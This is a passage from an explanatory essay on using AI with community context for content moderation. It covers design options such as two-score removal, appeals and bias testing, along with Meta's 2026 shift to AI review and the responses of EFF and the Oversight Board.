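For forums without a record, *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) combines small models trained elsewhere. One version uses seven models, each trained on a different forum. Another uses five, each trained on a type of violation, such as incivility or spam. On 30 forums not used in training, the best F1 scores were 0.72 for the forum-based version and 0.67 for the violation-based one, compared with 0.66 for a single model trained on all seven forums.

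The forum-based version had the better average but was less dependable. In a comparison that used Llama models throughout, its scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.78 across the 30 forums, while those of the violation-based version stayed between 0.58 and 0.69. A small forum with unusual norms might reasonably prefer the violation-based version, since it can't know in advance whether the forum-based one will work poorly for it.

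### Context that can't remove a post by itself

Another way to reduce harm is to limit what context can do. The system scores each message twice, once from the words alone and once with community context, and removes it automatically only if both scores reach the threshold τ:

min(s_text, s_context) ≥ τ

When the two verdicts differ, the system leaves the message up or asks a person.

| From the words alone | With community context | Action |
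|---|---|---|
| Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Remove | Keep | Leave it up, or ask a person |
| Keep | Remove | Ask a person |
| Keep | Keep | Leave it up |

Under this rule, nobody automatically loses a post just because of the forum he uses or the people he knows. But if the text-only model flags the gay man who answers back in the mocking forum, context won't clear his post, because the forum's reputation also counts against it.

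The design also protects abusers in friendly forums. In the earlier invented example, the support forum had 1,000 ambiguous sentences, of which 800 were friendly and 200 abusive. Suppose the text-only model flags all of them and the community context reverses every flag. If the platform simply leaves them up, the 200 abusive sentences stay up along with the 800 friendly ones.

Having people review all 1,000 messages would solve the problem, but it would take five reviews to find each abusive message. Reviewing only reported messages would take less work. If members report 120 of the abusive messages and 40 of the friendly ones, people review 160 messages and the other 80 abusive ones stay up. Hostile visitors could waste the reviewers' time with false reports, but a report wouldn't remove anything by itself.

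Reviewers also need to see the context. A reviewer who sees only the sentence and a score of 0.85 has no more information than the text-only model. Liu and colleagues tested a tool with ten Reddit moderators, and it helped the moderators follow the surrounding conversation, which reviewers often lack.

The evidence for this design is mostly indirect. Zhan and colleagues recommend using precise models to remove messages automatically and models that catch more violations to refer messages to moderators. They base this advice on the error rates they measured rather than on a trial in a live forum. The benefits would also be uneven, because context can prevent a removal only in forums that the system models well, which will tend to be the large ones.

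### Letting authors explain on appeal

A platform can avoid profiling authors by letting them supply the missing context. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals*, people have been able to add an explanation to an appeal on Facebook since August 2023 and on Instagram since November 2023, after the Oversight Board recommended a related change in 2021. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* credits the option with limiting wrongful removals of satire and similar posts.

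A user's explanation can supply facts that a model would otherwise have to infer. In one of the slur cases that the Oversight Board decided in June 2026, a Turkish speaker in Berlin had posted a video describing themselves with a word that translates as the f-slur. In their appeal, they explained that they belonged to the group the slur targets and that the word was reclaimed.

An appeal lets people choose what to disclose and when, which is much less intrusive than a stored profile. But the post has already come down, abusers can lie, and few people may bother to appeal. If one in twenty of the 800 friendly authors in the support forum appealed, even a flawless process would restore only 40 posts.

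Appeals can also pressure people to come out. A form that asks "Are you a member of this group?" forces a man who has told nobody to choose between his secret and his post. A better form would ask how he was using the flagged word and whom he was talking to. He could answer "joking with friends after a meet-up", and a reviewer could check that against the thread. The platform should keep the answer for that appeal only.

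### Collecting less and deleting it sooner

The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) has fields for the message author's username, biography, country, follower count and recent posts, alongside the content under review. A template like this gives the model personal information by default, even when the message is plainly harmless.

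A more careful system would first judge a message against the forum's rules and fetch the author's earlier posts only if the case remained unclear. If a platform handled a million messages a day and 10,000 remained unclear, the system would fetch 10,000 histories instead of a million. It could delete each copied history when the time for appeals ends, record which staff looked at it, and never store a guess about the author's identity.

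Without a person's history, a system might lose very little accuracy, given how little biographies helped in the MultiPRIDE competition. Repeat abuse would be harder to handle, because a moderator who can't see old violations may treat a persistent harasser as a newcomer. Keeping only a short record of confirmed violations would solve most of that problem.

A complete ban on looking at who wrote a message would go too far. Abonizio and colleagues found that moderators commonly check a person's biography and past posts before deciding. Checking these for a single disputed message exposes far less personal information than profiling every author.

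### A test to run before launch

All these designs can fail in ways that an average score doesn't show, so a platform should test its system before launch on messages with known answers. The model should judge each message three times, once with its real community, once with a different community, and once with none.

Comparing the model's decisions with and without the true community shows how many the context corrects and how many it makes wrong. Giving the model a different community tests whether it uses the right information. If any community's name improves the results as much as the true one, the extra text may only have made the model more lenient.

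The platform should report the counts separately for small communities and for people who aren't typical of their forum. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Messages from | Number | Errors, no community | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors, true community | Errors, different community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical members of large forums | 8,000 | 800 | 320 | 80 | 560 | 960 |
| Untypical members of large forums | 1,000 | 150 | 20 | 70 | 200 | 140 |
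| Small communities | 1,000 | 120 | 30 | 40 | 130 | 125 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,070 | 370 | 190 | 890 | 1,225 |

Accuracy rises from 89.3% to 91.1%, but untypical members would get 50 more wrong decisions than before. A platform that looked only at accuracy would miss this and launch the system. These members would do better if their messages were labeled as coming from another forum, which suggests that their own forum's reputation is causing the errors.

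Some of these differences could be chance. A simple check uses the number of spoiled decisions, S, and corrected ones, C:

z = (S − C) / √(S + C)

If the messages are independent, z seldom exceeds about 2 by chance. For atypical members, z is 50/√90, or 5.3, so context clearly harms them. For small communities, z is 10/√70, or 1.2, so the platform needs more messages to tell whether context harms them.

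The platform can limit how context affects decisions for all members. It can't fix this by switching context off only for untypical members, because it would have to identify them first. Suppose that of the 70 decisions context made wrong, 55 removed acceptable messages and 15 let abusive ones through, and that of the 20 it corrected, 15 kept acceptable messages up and 5 removed abusive ones. If context can only prevent removals, the 55 wrongful removals disappear, but so do the 5 correct ones. That leaves 150 errors, the same number as without community context, and people could review the 60 messages that context would have caused the system to remove.

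The hardest part of the test is finding members who aren't typical of their community without profiling everyone. The platform can ask for volunteers. It can also look for acceptable messages in forums where moderators remove a lot, and for abuse in forums where they remove little. People who have read the thread should label the messages, because a test that treats past removals as correct will reward a model for copying the moderators' mistakes. Running the model twice on the same messages, with no community given, would also show how many decisions change by chance.

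The computing is cheap compared with the labelling. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, judging 4,000 posts with Gemini cost at most $49, so 30,000 judgments would cost less than $400 at that rate.

### Meta's move to AI review

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years, each once it had consistently outperformed existing methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Meta expects the systems to work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and to adapt to regional slang, code words and "niche subcultures".

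Meta has shifted content review to AI quickly. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported in June that AI was already doing half of the company's content review. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta wanted the share to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

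In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the result was a mess. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises their complaints that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some teams have lost a third or half of their staff, and users find it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations.

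Both accounts could be true. In an invented example, human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 60 on posts from large communities and 40 on posts from small ones. If AI makes 40 and 47, the total falls by 13% even though mistakes on posts from small communities rise. Meta's average is consistent with a pattern like this, but the employees' accounts aren't enough to establish it, since they are anecdotes from people whose colleagues have lost their jobs.

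Human reviewers don't always have much context, either. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, which criticises the cuts, reports that Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala around the time of Sri Lanka's anti-Muslim riots in 2018. A model that reads Sinhala reasonably well could improve on that, but people who know the country would still need to check for its mistakes.

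### Recommendations that conflict

*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, July 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, makes eight recommendations. As a warning, it cites leaked Meta documents showing that the company's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. EFF wants companies to use automation to help human moderators, not replace them, and to disclose when they use it. It also wants companies to audit their systems and vendors, and to publish assessments of their effect on human rights. EFF says users should be able to add context when they appeal, and humans should decide those appeals. In the last two recommendations, EFF asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate technical choices that favour or disfavour particular speech.

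The Oversight Board has been more welcoming. In March, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in neglected languages, but that it still struggled with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones. On 1 October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) opened an inquiry that will produce guidance for the whole industry. The Board asked the public how systems should pass cases to people, how models can use context without bias, and how outsiders should test them. It will draw on confidential early access to Meta's new system, so outsiders may not be able to check everything the Board relies on.

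Some of this advice conflicts. EFF wants people to decide appeals, but an article on Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal website, argues that requiring a person to review every complaint is counterproductive and that human review should improve the system as a whole. Studying patterns is a good way to find a rule that works badly for a whole forum, but it does little for the man in the mocking forum, whose case depends on what he was replying to. People could decide the appeals in which an author supplies new context and review a random sample of the others, although EU law sets its own minimum for human involvement.

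Sending more cases to human moderators also exposes them to more abuse. EFF itself says the main benefit of automation is sparing moderators from disturbing material. A platform can limit this exposure by sending moderators the ambiguous messages and letting software handle the clearly abusive ones.

Collecting less data also makes it harder to audit for bias. Openness has a drawback too, because abusers can read the same policy that members need to see in order to challenge it. A forum's own rules should usually be public, because people can't follow rules they haven't seen. Keeping a list of newly discovered code words private for a while is easier to justify.

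In its reply to the Guardian, Meta also promised that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules. That promise is hard to reconcile with letting each community write its own policies, unless the shared rules are only a minimum. Meta could still give a model local vocabulary without breaking the promise.
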